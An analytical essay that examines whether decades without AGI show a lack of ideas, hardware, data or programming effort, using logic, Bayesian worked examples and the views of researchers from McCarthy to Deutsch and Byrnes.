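# "It Would Have Been Done 50 Years Ago": Is AI Hard for Want of Code or for Want of Ideas?

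## What the argument says and what it takes for granted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people can do, such as holding a conversation, learning a trade, proving a theorem and running an office. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the research field that set out to build such a machine. They wanted ten people to spend two months of the following summer working on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these. Before about 2005, authors usually called this goal "AI".

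The goal turned out to need far more than a summer, and one short argument draws a lesson from the delay. If AGI were only a matter of programming, it runs, "it would have been done 50 years ago." The wording has no traceable author. Spelled out, the inference has three lines:

1. If AGI were only a programming task, programmers would have finished it decades ago.
2. They did not.
3. So AGI is not only a programming task.

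In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for general readers, John McCarthy (2007) mentions people who made a stronger argument, that AI must be impossible because it had not yet reached human level. The three lines do not support that conclusion. They imply that something besides code was missing, but it may still be found.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The second line also holds, since nobody had such a machine fifty years ago, in 1976, or in 2000. That line is about the past, so it doesn't depend on whether AGI has now arrived. People argue about that because language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, do so much intellectual work. But even if everyone agreed that AGI was here, one could still ask what had delayed it since 1976. The argument therefore depends on the first line, and in particular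 on the phrase "only a programming task."

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. Hardware is the machine that carries them out, and its relevant features here are speed, memory and price. An idea is a method that a competent programmer can turn into instructions once somebody has thought of it. Data are the examples and facts a program works from, such as photographs or text.

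Training makes the word "code" ambiguous. People write the rules of an ordinary program, but for a trained one they write a procedure that sets the program's internal numbers automatically from data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, describes the standard case, a neural network that labels pictures. Each artificial neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s to a value between zero and one with the function f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose a neuron that should detect cats receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 and has the weights 2 and −1. The sum is 1.5 and the output about 0.82, which means "probably a cat." If the picture shows a car, the procedure adjusts the weights so that the output falls; with a first weight of 1 it would be about 0.62. When this is repeated over millions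 of labelled pictures and many layers of neurons, the network becomes good at recognising cats. The programmers wrote the training procedure without specifying what a cat looks like, and the weights that let the network recognise one came from the data.

The inference is meant to refute what we can call the code-only hypothesis, the claim that the ideas and machines needed for AGI are already available and only the program remains to be written.

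### Typing out a design and finding one

"Only a programming task" can mean that somebody already has the design and only has to type it out. It can also mean that the result will be a program, and that people will find its design by writing programs and watching how they behave. The inference is strong against the claim that AGI is a programming task in the first sense but weak against the same claim in the second, and much of its appeal comes from switching between the two senses.

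The rules for a payroll system exist on paper before the programmer arrives: multiply hours by the hourly rate, add overtime, subtract tax according to a table, print the cheque. A clerk can follow them and check the program's output by hand. When a job is like this and the customer wants it done, it gets done. The software engineer Frederick Brooks recalls in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that in 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer would pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 office machine bought a payroll package off the shelf and adapted the office to it. In Brooks's account, the packages had not changed much, but custom programs had become more expensive relative to the machine. If someone reported that no company had managed to computerise its payroll after decades of trying, it would be right to suspect that the difficulty was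 more than writing the code. If AGI had been a job of this sort, somebody would very probably have finished it, since the rewards are far larger.

A programmer in 1976 who tried to write a program that understands jokes would not have known what instructions to write. In one joke, a man walks into a library and asks for fish and chips. The librarian tells him, "This is a library." The man apologises and whispers, "Fish and chips, please." To get the joke, one has to know that people are supposed to be quiet in libraries, that libraries don't sell food, that the librarian was objecting to the request for food, and that the man thinks the objection was to his voice. Most people understand this in a second but could not write down how they do it. We should expect programmers who lack the design for such a program to fail for decades, even if the design, once found, is just a program.

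Frederick Brooks thinks that most software is closer to the joke than the payroll example suggests. He says the hard thing about building software is "deciding what one wants to say ..." and that coding mistakes are "fuzz" compared with mistakes in the conception. Customers cannot fully specify what they want before they have tried some versions of it, so the builders make a prototype, show it, and revise. Brooks also cites the computer scientist David Parnas's point that to get a program, someone usually has to specify the method of solving the problem as well as the problem itself. "Explain why this is funny" is a clear problem, but it doesn't include a method. If "programming" includes finding the method, as it does for Brooks, the first line of the inference loses most of its force, because nothing guarantees that people will find methods on a schedule.

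This ambiguity dates from the start of the field. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but said the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of them. That could mean a shortage of labour or of ideas, and their two-month plan only makes sense if the ideas were close at hand.

A long wait also doesn't show that the missing design is big or complicated. In the recorded remark *AI will be simple*, McCarthy imagines that AI takes 200 years and that somebody then writes the textbook. The hardest part to write, he says, would be explaining why people hadn't thought of it 200 years earlier. His precedent is logic. Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional calculus, the simple algebra of "and," "or" and "not" that any student can now learn in a week. Boole supplied it some 150 years later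 but missed the next step.

### From long effort to a hard goal

Rodney Brooks (2018) makes a more careful version of the argument in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He writes that researchers aimed for human-level intelligence for six decades and nobody came close. He concludes that it "is a very hard goal", not that the researchers were lazy or dull.

The remark supports the inference, because the first line fails if hardly anyone was trying. Brooks puts the effort since 1956 at a million person-years of research or more, whereas Alan Turing had guessed that three thousand would be enough. Computer vision alone held at least four major conferences a year for over thirty-five years, and one of its half-dozen main journals had published 2,080 articles, so neglect is not a plausible explanation. But those person-years were spread across dozens of specialities, such as planning,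 speech and robot navigation, each with its own problems and often its own journals. Brooks insists that general intelligence was always the ultimate goal. That may be true of the researchers' hopes, but it does not follow that they spent a million person-years building a general machine.

"Hard" is also a weaker conclusion than "not only a programming task." A job can be hard because it needs an enormous amount of code, because nobody knows how to do it, or because the machines are too slow. Brooks leans toward the second explanation. In a reply to a reader below the essay, Brooks compares AI with chemistry, which took centuries of work and went down wrong paths. Brooks distinguishes this kind of research from engineering and places AI mostly in its "research infancy."

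AI has taken a long time, but the remark cannot show how far it still has to go. In the same essay, Brooks told journalists in April 2018 that AGI was not coming any time soon and that the field was at no sudden inflection point. Yet the key paper behind language models, the biggest advance since then, had already appeared in June 2017, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, describes those models as sixty years in the making, starting with the dominant artificial neuron of 1960, and says the approach was declared dead many times along the way.

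### Grind and insight

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates predictions that AI will come from grind, meaning lots of hard work and money, from predictions that it will need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. A later version of the argument, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), adds the point that matters most for the inference: with grind, people can be confident that the work and resources will get them to the goal.

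People forecast grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of video games, which need plenty of creative design but still tend to come out fairly close to the announced date. Their extreme case is Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, which averages the efforts of a great many engineers. For insight, they give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open, and ask how anyone could predict when it would be proved. AI could be even harder to forecast, because mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove, whereas nobody could say which insights AI needed. Any one of several insights might have been enough, which would improve the odds, but Armstrong and Sotala want good grounds for assuming so.

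In these terms, the argument is that if AGI took only grind, decades of grind would have produced it. Typing out a known design is grind, but finding a design usually takes both grind and insight, since people stumble on ideas by grinding through failed programs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the distinction is one of degree, and Rodney Brooks's forecasting record shows how blurred it can get. On the first day of 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. Both predictions turned out right, as he records in his scorecard, though he attributes the date to luck and admits he had no idea that the big thing would be language models. An experienced researcher may be able to guess roughly how often insights arrive without being able to foresee what they will be.

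"Not only programming" does not imply that a great idea is missing, because AI might instead require better chips, and waiting for those is also grind. Armstrong and Sotala classify forecasts of the form "computers will reach the power of the brain, and then we will have AI" as grind, and criticise them for seldom showing that no new ideas are needed. They make an exception for whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer, where they find the case for grind convincing. If one of these forecasts were correct, AGI would have been out of reach in 1976 and the third line of the inference would be true, even though no insight was missing.

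### What could have been missing

Four candidates are worth keeping apart: labour, ideas, hardware and data.

According to the code-only hypothesis, AI is hard because it takes so much labour. McCarthy reports that in 2007 a few people thought human-level intelligence would come from writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. This view withstands the inference only if the job is too large for all the work so far to have finished it.

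Most AI researchers, according to McCarthy, believed instead that the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict the date. Some thought it also needed much faster computers, but McCarthy thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them." Thirty years before 2007 is 1977, almost exactly the date in the slogan. On McCarthy's view, the machines of fifty years ago were fast enough, and the whole delay is due to not knowing what program to write.

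People forget that a lack of data could also have held AI back, perhaps because data is now so easy to get. Rodney Brooks describes how researchers in the early 1960s got a picture into a computer. They took a photograph on film, made a print, fixed it to a drum, and turned the drum past a single light sensor that read the brightness point by point. In the late 1970s, capturing a digital image directly still required twenty or thirty pounds of equipment costing tens of thousands of dollars. A method that learns from millions of labelled pictures would have been of little use to these researchers, however clever they were and however fast their computers.

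The candidates also depend on one another, which makes the history hard to interpret. Back propagation, the technique that lets a network correct the weights in all its layers after a mistake, dates from the 1980s, when most networks had two or three layers. Brooks explains that making it work on deeper networks required far more computing power, a change to the function inside each neuron, and a way of training the network in stages. Until researchers had those, they wrongly believed the idea had failed. "We all had decided that back propagation was a dead end," Brooks told a reader in 2018.

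## What decades without success can and cannot prove

The inference has the form "if P, then Q; not Q; so not P," which logicians call denying the consequent. For example, if it had rained, the street would be wet. The street is dry, so it hasn't rained. The form is valid, but the first premise may depend on unstated conditions. A street under a roof stays dry when it rains, so anyone who concludes from a dry street that it hasn't rained also assumes that the street has no roof.

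Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for unstated assumptions like this in every claim about future AI, because these assumptions show where people actually disagree. One argument they analyse comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Lucas had to assume that a program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, who instantly proves everything provable, than like a person. Whether that is true is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

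The slogan about AGI rests on four assumptions:

- Effort: enough people worked on it.
- Motive: they had good reason to finish.
- Know-how: they knew what to write.
- Machines: the computers of the time could run the program.

If all four had held, AGI would have existed by 2000. It did not, so at least one of them was false, but we can't infer which from this alone. The code-only hypothesis assumes that we had the know-how and the machines, so the absence of AGI refutes it only if we are already sure that the effort and motive were there too.

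The field could have failed to build AGI because the effort was too small. Rodney Brooks estimated that the whole field had put in a million person-years or more since 1956. If the program needed ten million, a million would have been only a tenth of the work, even if programmers had known exactly what to write, had good enough machines and wanted badly to finish. AGI would then have been only a programming task, and the slogan would be wrong. How large the job might be is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence is Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

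A lack of motive has the same effect. If every laboratory needs something to show its funders within three years, and the AGI program does nothing useful until it is complete, each laboratory will sensibly choose a smaller project. A feasible program may then go unwritten for decades, even if everyone wants AGI to exist, because no laboratory gains by writing only part of it.

Decades without success could have come from missing know-how or from weak machines. Most people who repeat the slogan have the first explanation in mind, that somebody still had to think of something. But a person with a perfect design in 1976 and a computer a million times too slow would have had as little to show as a person with no design.

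Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing claims that rest on a historical pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the claim would still hold. They apply this test to the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great economic transformation from the dates of earlier ones such as farming and industry. The model does badly because Europe might have industrialised much later without its coal. Moore's law does better, although it may depend on a free market.

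We can try the same test on the slogan. If governments had stopped paying for computer research in 1960, or the microchip had arrived thirty years late, there would still have been no AGI in 2000. People could then have made the same three-line argument just as confidently, even if only the programming remained to be done. The strength of the slogan therefore depends on how well we know how hard people tried and what they had to work with. Armstrong and colleagues observe that exposing assumptions usually leaves a weaker claim that is more likely to be true. Here, the weaker claim is that AGI was not a programming job small enough to be finished with the effort people actually made.

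### A worked example

Since nobody can be certain about the four assumptions, it makes more sense to ask how far the long failure should shift our beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the probability you gave each hypothesis beforehand (the prior) and multiply it by how probable that hypothesis made what you then saw (the likelihood). Divide each product by the sum of all the products, and you have the new probabilities (the posteriors):

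P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [sum of the same product over all the hypotheses]

Here E is fifty years without AGI. For simplicity, suppose exactly one thing was missing: code, ideas or hardware. Each gets a prior of one third. The likelihoods below are made up to show how the calculation works. If code was missing, fifty years of failure would be surprising, so the likelihood of E is 0.05. If ideas were missing, somebody might well have had them in that time, but probably not, so the likelihood is 0.7. If the hardware was too weak, failure was nearly guaranteed whatever the programmers did, so the likelihood is 0.95.

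| What was missing | Prior | Likelihood of fifty years' failure | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only code | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Ideas | 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.233 | 41% |
| Hardware | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 56% |

The code-only hypothesis becomes very unlikely. Ideas and hardware started out equally likely and end at odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of hardware, but these numbers are guesses, and a modest change in them would reverse the order. Adding data as a fourth candidate, with the same likelihood as hardware, changes little. Code-only falls to 2%, ideas get 26%, and hardware and data get 36% each. We need other evidence to tell whether ideas, hardware or data was missing.

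The figure of 0.05 corresponds to programmers having about a 6% chance of finishing the job each year. At that rate, they would still have had a 54% chance of failing for ten years in a row, so in 1966 the same argument would have lowered the probability of the code-only hypothesis only from 33% to about 22%. Fifty years of failure are much stronger evidence than ten, provided that people kept trying.

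Suppose instead that the program needs far more labour than anyone has ever spent on it. We would then expect fifty years of failure even if only the code were missing, so the likelihood of the code-only hypothesis rises from 0.05 to 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, the posteriors are about 35% for code, 27% for ideas and 37% for hardware. These are close to the one third each that we started with, so the failures are only weak evidence for or against any of the three hypotheses.

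Most people will be unsure which version of the code-only hypothesis to test. Suppose they give a 20% chance that the job, if it is only code, is one of these enormous ones. The combined likelihood is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, and the probability of the code-only hypothesis is about 12%. More than four-fifths of that 12% comes from the enormous job. The failure has mostly ruled out a program of moderate size, so anyone defending the code-only hypothesis has to claim that the program is enormous.

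Priors matter as well. Someone who began 90% sure that only code was missing, with 5% each for ideas and hardware, and who accepts the likelihoods in the table, also arrives at 35% for code, 27% for ideas and 37% for hardware. The argument has greatly reduced this person's confidence that only code was missing.

A long failure can support a conclusion even when no one can say what was missing. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls a seminar in September 2025 at which someone asked whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answered that people had struggled with it for so long that, if anything happened in the near term, AI would probably be involved. His answer leaves open whether a proof was near. It relies only on the point that methods that have failed for a very long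 time are unlikely to succeed next year, so a quick success would probably need something new. The same reasoning applies to AGI after decades of ordinary programming, and it is more modest than the slogan "It would have been done 50 years ago."

### The mirror-image argument

People also use this reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a simple idea were enough for AGI, someone would have found it, and since nobody has, no such idea exists and progress has to come from bigger computers and a great deal of engineering. This argument has the same form and the same weak points. It works only if enough people looked for the idea, had a reason to look, and could have recognised and tested it once they had it.

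The two arguments support different conclusions. Anyone who thinks a missing idea would have turned up within fifty years should lower the likelihood in the "ideas" row of the table. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 changes the posteriors to 4% for code, 17% for ideas and 79% for hardware. A person who finds both arguments convincing should therefore conclude that the obstacle was probably hardware (or data). Many people who use the slogan to show that a great insight is missing would not want to accept that conclusion.

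*Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about questions such as how plausible it is that a valuable idea could be overlooked for decades. It starts from an old joke in which one economist sees a $20 bill on the pavement and the other says it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up. The second economist's argument is weak on a quiet street, but reasonable if the bill has been on the floor of a busy station for several hours.

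Yudkowsky asks who could take an opportunity and what they would gain. Thousands of well-paid specialists look for mispriced Microsoft shares, any of them can act alone, and whoever is right makes money, so an amateur who thinks he has found a mispricing is almost certainly mistaken. Treatments for winter depression attract far less competition. Yudkowsky searched for trials of much brighter light for patients whom the standard light box had not helped, and found none. He tried it anyway, hanging about 130 bulbs around the home, and reports that they mostly cured his wife's depression. One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, but it was reasonable to try because few people had much to gain from trying it first.

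Yudkowsky's chapter *Living in an inadequate world* describes people who make the opposite mistake. They plunge into a problem without checking whether others are already competing hard over it, and they fail, usually because they assume doing better on the thing they personally care about will be enough.

Research falls somewhere between the share market and the light bulbs. In Yudkowsky's simplified model, academics compete for citations and funders compete for prestige. A project that offers little of either can stay undone even if it would be enormously useful, and one unusual researcher cannot get it done without an equally unusual funder. AGI promised vast rewards to whoever finished it, but a scientist in 1985 had to live on grants and publications, so an unfashionable approach that would take fifteen years to show results was a poor career choice. The assumption that someone would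 already have taken a good opportunity is fair for AI since companies began to spend billions on it, but I would not extend it to the decades before.

### Byrnes and the simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that an undiscovered idea of this kind exists. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering. He sets a high standard for AGI, which should be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help.

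Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes sees it as more or less a single learning procedure that starts from a random state, and thinks it accounts for most of human intelligence. Its design has to fit into the genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does everything the cortex does. So there is at least one important learning method that nobody has found, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

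This is a good reply to anyone who thinks everything that can be found has been found, but it is less clear that what remains is simple. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that takes the same side as Byrnes, contrasts two views of the brain. In the first, the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, and learning only adjusts them. In the second, most of the brain is one general learner, an idea that goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple and uniform architecture. If the first view is right, the brain proves that general intelligence is possible but gives no reason to expect a short recipe for it.

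People also point to how quickly humans learn. A teenager can drive after about thirty hours of practice, while self-driving cars need vastly more, which seems to show that the brain uses a method that engineers lack. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world, and that the thirty hours add only a little to that. A critic in the discussion there agreed that the comparison was unfair, but replied that the point had been that we still don't have AGI. That returns us to the original question, since this is the fact everyone is trying to explain.

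Byrnes considers the objection that someone would already have found the idea. He concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, many years after people could first have had them, though wheeled suitcases did. Nuclear chain reactions are a more instructive case. One can say that nobody could have produced them earlier because the physics was missing, but Byrnes asks why AI today couldn't be missing some equally basic piece of understanding. Whether an idea "could have come earlier" depends on whether we treat the knowledge behind it as given or as part of what people had to discover.

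Byrnes also compared the missing idea to the Riemann hypothesis. That problem was still open in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of eternal fame, and he guessed that it was just hard. He imagined an opponent arguing that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, and that such a hard problem must have an extraordinarily intricate proof. He answered both claims with "Maybe! But not necessarily."

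The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Anthropic's AI models in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used its model Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines within a week.

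The outcome favours the imagined opponent on money, because the proof came out of an industry that had spent many billions, though not on this problem. Intricacy is harder to judge. The first version was more than two hundred times as long as the shorter one, so the size of a first solution is a bad guide to how much the problem required. But 76,000 lines is still a lot, and the count includes every small step that a human reader would skip, so it doesn't measure how simple the central idea is. The proof also counts against another expectation in the essay, that language models would remain helpful tools on a par with programming software and would not become researchers themselves.

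### Objections to a sudden discovery

Byrnes draws much stronger conclusions from the simple core. He guesses that someone who had it could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics processor. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects it to take zero to thirty person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

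The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's essay, disagrees that this follows. Language models also have a simple core, which Greenblatt says would fit into a thirty-page guide, yet they took many years of research and development. He expects the first versions of any new method to be inefficient, to run on huge clusters of machines, and to learn from human text much as language models do. He thinks somebody with a big cluster would use a cruder version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. Byrnes stood by his view in July 2026, answering that the long run of improvements in language models comes from things specific to them, particularly their dependence on data and computing.

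The mirror-image argument depends heavily on whether part of the idea would partly work. Another commenter argued that it should. Evolution proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful at the time, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty, and researchers who had found five of them would have something to show. Someone replied by comparing the research to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in. If the commenter is right, decades with nothing to show are strong evidence that researchers are far from the goal or that there is no such goal, but if the reply is right, they are what we should expect until the discovery.

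In the same discussion, one reader made the mirror-image argument that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, so if language models stall, there is no reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Another commenter found the weak premise, replying that the necessary experiments had only just become affordable. A human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. In 2025 a training run of that size cost around $200,000, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. The first reader asked why the comparison should use a single lifetime, when evolution had access to far more data than any one person, and the commenter agreed to give some weight to both.

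I find the point about cost persuasive but limited. A researcher who had the right idea in 1990 could not have run the experiment that would have convinced anyone, so most of the fifty years hardly count as a search. Made-up numbers again show how much this matters. Assume a 50% chance that a simple idea exists. If it doesn't, researchers are certain not to find it. If it does, and they could test their guesses all along, the chance of missing it for fifty years might be 30%. Fifty years without success would then lower the probability that it exists from 50% to 23%. If they could seldom test anything, the chance of missing it might be 90%, and the probability would drop only to 47%.

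### Why a found idea looks obvious

All of these likelihoods depend on judging how easily people could have had an idea earlier, and people judge this badly once they know the idea. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was easier to foresee than it was.

With discoveries, the reason is partly that the failed attempts are forgotten. Suppose there are a thousand plausible ways to build a learning machine, only one of them works, and the whole field can properly test ten a year. Finding the right one will take about fifty years on average. A student who is then told which one works can rebuild it in a month. The student compares one month with fifty years and wonders what everybody was doing, because no textbook mentions most of the other ways they tried.

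Byrnes's example is causal inference, the study of how to tell from data what causes what. Statisticians and others were confused about it for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others set out a framework that Byrnes calls simple and elegant. Someone who learns the framework today will find it hard to see why people were confused. McCarthy's imagined textbook author would have the same trouble with AI.

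This bias makes us underestimate how likely people were to miss an idea for fifty years, and so it lowers the figure of 0.7 in the table. We then look for another explanation for the delay. We may decide that the researchers were lazy or their funders foolish, in which case the effort premise appears to fail, or we may blame the whole delay on slow computers. Either explanation may be true, but the feeling that the idea was obvious is not evidence for it.

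People can make the opposite error about ideas that nobody has found yet. One of Byrnes's commenters suspects that people overlook a simple core already in front of them. In this commenter's view, the recipe for a language model is short, but its known parts look like a pile of tricks beside the brain's method, which seems simpler only because we don't know what is in it. Several quite different designs perform about as well as the standard one, which the commenter takes as a sign that most of the gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the designs might all share the same limitation.

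Hindsight also affects how we see the people who expected quick success. The Dartmouth plan for a summer's work on AI now seems comically optimistic, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field's early claims from outside, seems to have foreseen the trouble. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two as they would have looked at the time. The Dartmouth group were the experts, and by every reasonable measure their forecast should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus's.

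## Arguments from theory: a missing idea or machines too weak

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, made the best-known argument that AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet in a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody could program an AGI any better than Alan Turing could have.

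Deutsch first rules out the explanation that AGI is impossible. According to the known laws of physics, computation is universal, meaning that for anything a physical object does, some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate it in as much detail as we like. The brain is a physical object, so some program does what the brain does. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a review on the blog Conscious Entities, gives a shorter argument: if the brain can do it, it seems natural that a machine could. Deutsch's argument adds that the machine can be an ordinary computer, so only a program may be missing.

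Universality holds only if the computer "is given enough time and memory". Deutsch's argument therefore shows that a program exists, but not that it would have finished a single thought within a human lifetime on the computers of 1976. Anyone who thinks the hardware was too weak can still accept this step.

Deutsch thinks AI research has failed because researchers were mistaken about what they were trying to build. He argues that people differ from everything else we know of because they can create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He compares researchers who think a mind turns experiences and rewards into ideas to doctors who try to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. On this view, programmers have nothing to implement until philosophers can say how guessing and criticism produce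 an explanation.

His full essay illustrates this with calendars. Every year of Deutsch's early life began with "19". A machine that only extended the pattern would have predicted the same for the year after 1999, but people expected 2000 because they knew how calendars work. In a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader objected that people learn about calendars from parents and teachers, which is also past experience. That is a good answer to this example, and a program trained on books that explain calendars would predict 2000 too. But the objection doesn't explain how anybody first devised a calendar, which is the kind of thinking Deutsch wants to understand.

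Finally, Deutsch argues that the missing idea should be fairly small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the instructions for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that the answer "cannot be all that difficult" and that a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

This is the weakest step. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, which could hold up to nine megabytes of information, although most of the differences probably do nothing. More importantly, those differences modify an animal that can already see, remember and find its way around a forest. Engineers start without those abilities, so they might need an enormous program to match what was a small addition for an ape. The genetic difference also fits a hardware explanation. A human brain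 is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and growing more of the same tissue might take only a few genetic changes.

### A task with no specification

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argued that ordinary programming could not produce an AGI. He called creating one "fundamentally different from any other programming task". For a normal program, somebody can say in advance which outputs would be correct. An AGI might learn to win at chess, but it might also refuse to play, or go for the most interesting position instead of the winning one. Deutsch concluded that developers would have to give up training a program to meet a testable objective, and he thought the job was closer to raising a child.

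Nobody can specify how to understand a joke, but we can recognise a good explanation of one, and developers can train a program on those judgments. Deutsch agrees that we would recognise an AGI if we saw one, but thinks this won't help us make it.

Language models are an awkward case for this view. Their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text and then reward them for good answers, which is the technique Deutsch wanted to drop. If a system built this way turned out to be an AGI, he would have been wrong about how to get there. But Deutsch said, in a talk summarised in Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Anyone who accepts this will see decades without progress toward AGI no matter how much AI improves, so the record of failure is partly a result of the definition.

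In September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for AGI to Deutsch. He imagined a future GPT-8 that worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity, and could tell the story of how it had done so and why it had chosen the problem. Its output would still look like a language model's. Deutsch agreed that this would be AGI, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI…*. The article's author objected that such a machine might not be good at much else.

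Deutsch treats a person's story as at least as important as the physics. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story" and that thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. He hadn't changed his forecast by December 2025, when he told The Spectator (*David Deutsch*, 2025) that AGI was nowhere near and that existing language models "are not the way to achieve it".

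By agreeing to the test, Deutsch still exposes his explanation to evidence. If a language model passed, its developers would have built an AGI without first solving the philosophical problem, and the lack of a solution could no longer explain the delay. Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved that philosophy must come first. He told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. He has proved, however, that if quantum theory is true, Turing's conjecture about universal computers holds in physics. His claim that an AGI program is possible therefore has much better support than his explanation of why nobody has written one.

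### Goertzel's three mundane reasons

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had spent years trying to build an AGI, replied to Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible and that nobody had built it, but he disputed Deutsch's inference that the failure was due to a missing philosophical idea. He thought the failure had three more ordinary explanations: computers had been far too weak until very recently, hardly anyone had funded work aimed at general intelligence, and combining the parts of an AGI was hard.

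The parts he meant were methods for things like perception, memory, learning and reasoning. Researchers had versions of all of these, but a mind needs them to help one another. When a reasoning program gets stuck among millions of possible deductions, for example, it could use memory to find the ones that had been useful before. Goertzel called this cognitive synergy and compared the brain's parts to the organs of the body, which evolved to work together. Simply connecting six programs that six laboratories had written separately would not produce it.

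The first two reasons have held up well. Companies have since put far more money and computing power into AI, and the systems have improved enormously. This progress removes Deutsch's grounds for thinking that only a philosophical error could explain sixty years of failure, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about what AGI requires.

The third reason has held up less well. Goertzel had a stake in it, since his own project attempted this kind of integration, but the big advance came from language models, which use one large, fairly uniform network to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning together. Developers now connect these models to search engines, memory and other software, but the models were already impressive without them. It is also hard to say whether integration counts as labour or as an idea. It is labour if a team can achieve it by trying combinations until one works, but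 if nobody knows what makes the parts work together, Goertzel is himself describing a missing idea.

### McCarthy on fast computers and slow thinkers

McCarthy agreed with Deutsch that ideas were missing, but he expected them to come from computer science and logic. His view barely changed over more than thirty years. In the 1970s, he answered the mathematician James Lighthill's report criticising the field in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He said AI still had no fully general way to represent information. People occasionally invented schemes that were supposed to handle any problem once they had the relevant knowledge, and twice the people involved published predictions of what computers would soon do. McCarthy remarked that the predictions might have come true if they had been right about their schemes. He thought one such scheme would probably work eventually.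 McCarthy (1989) still wrote in a lecture text, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, that the goal needed "major conceptual advances" and was probably far off.

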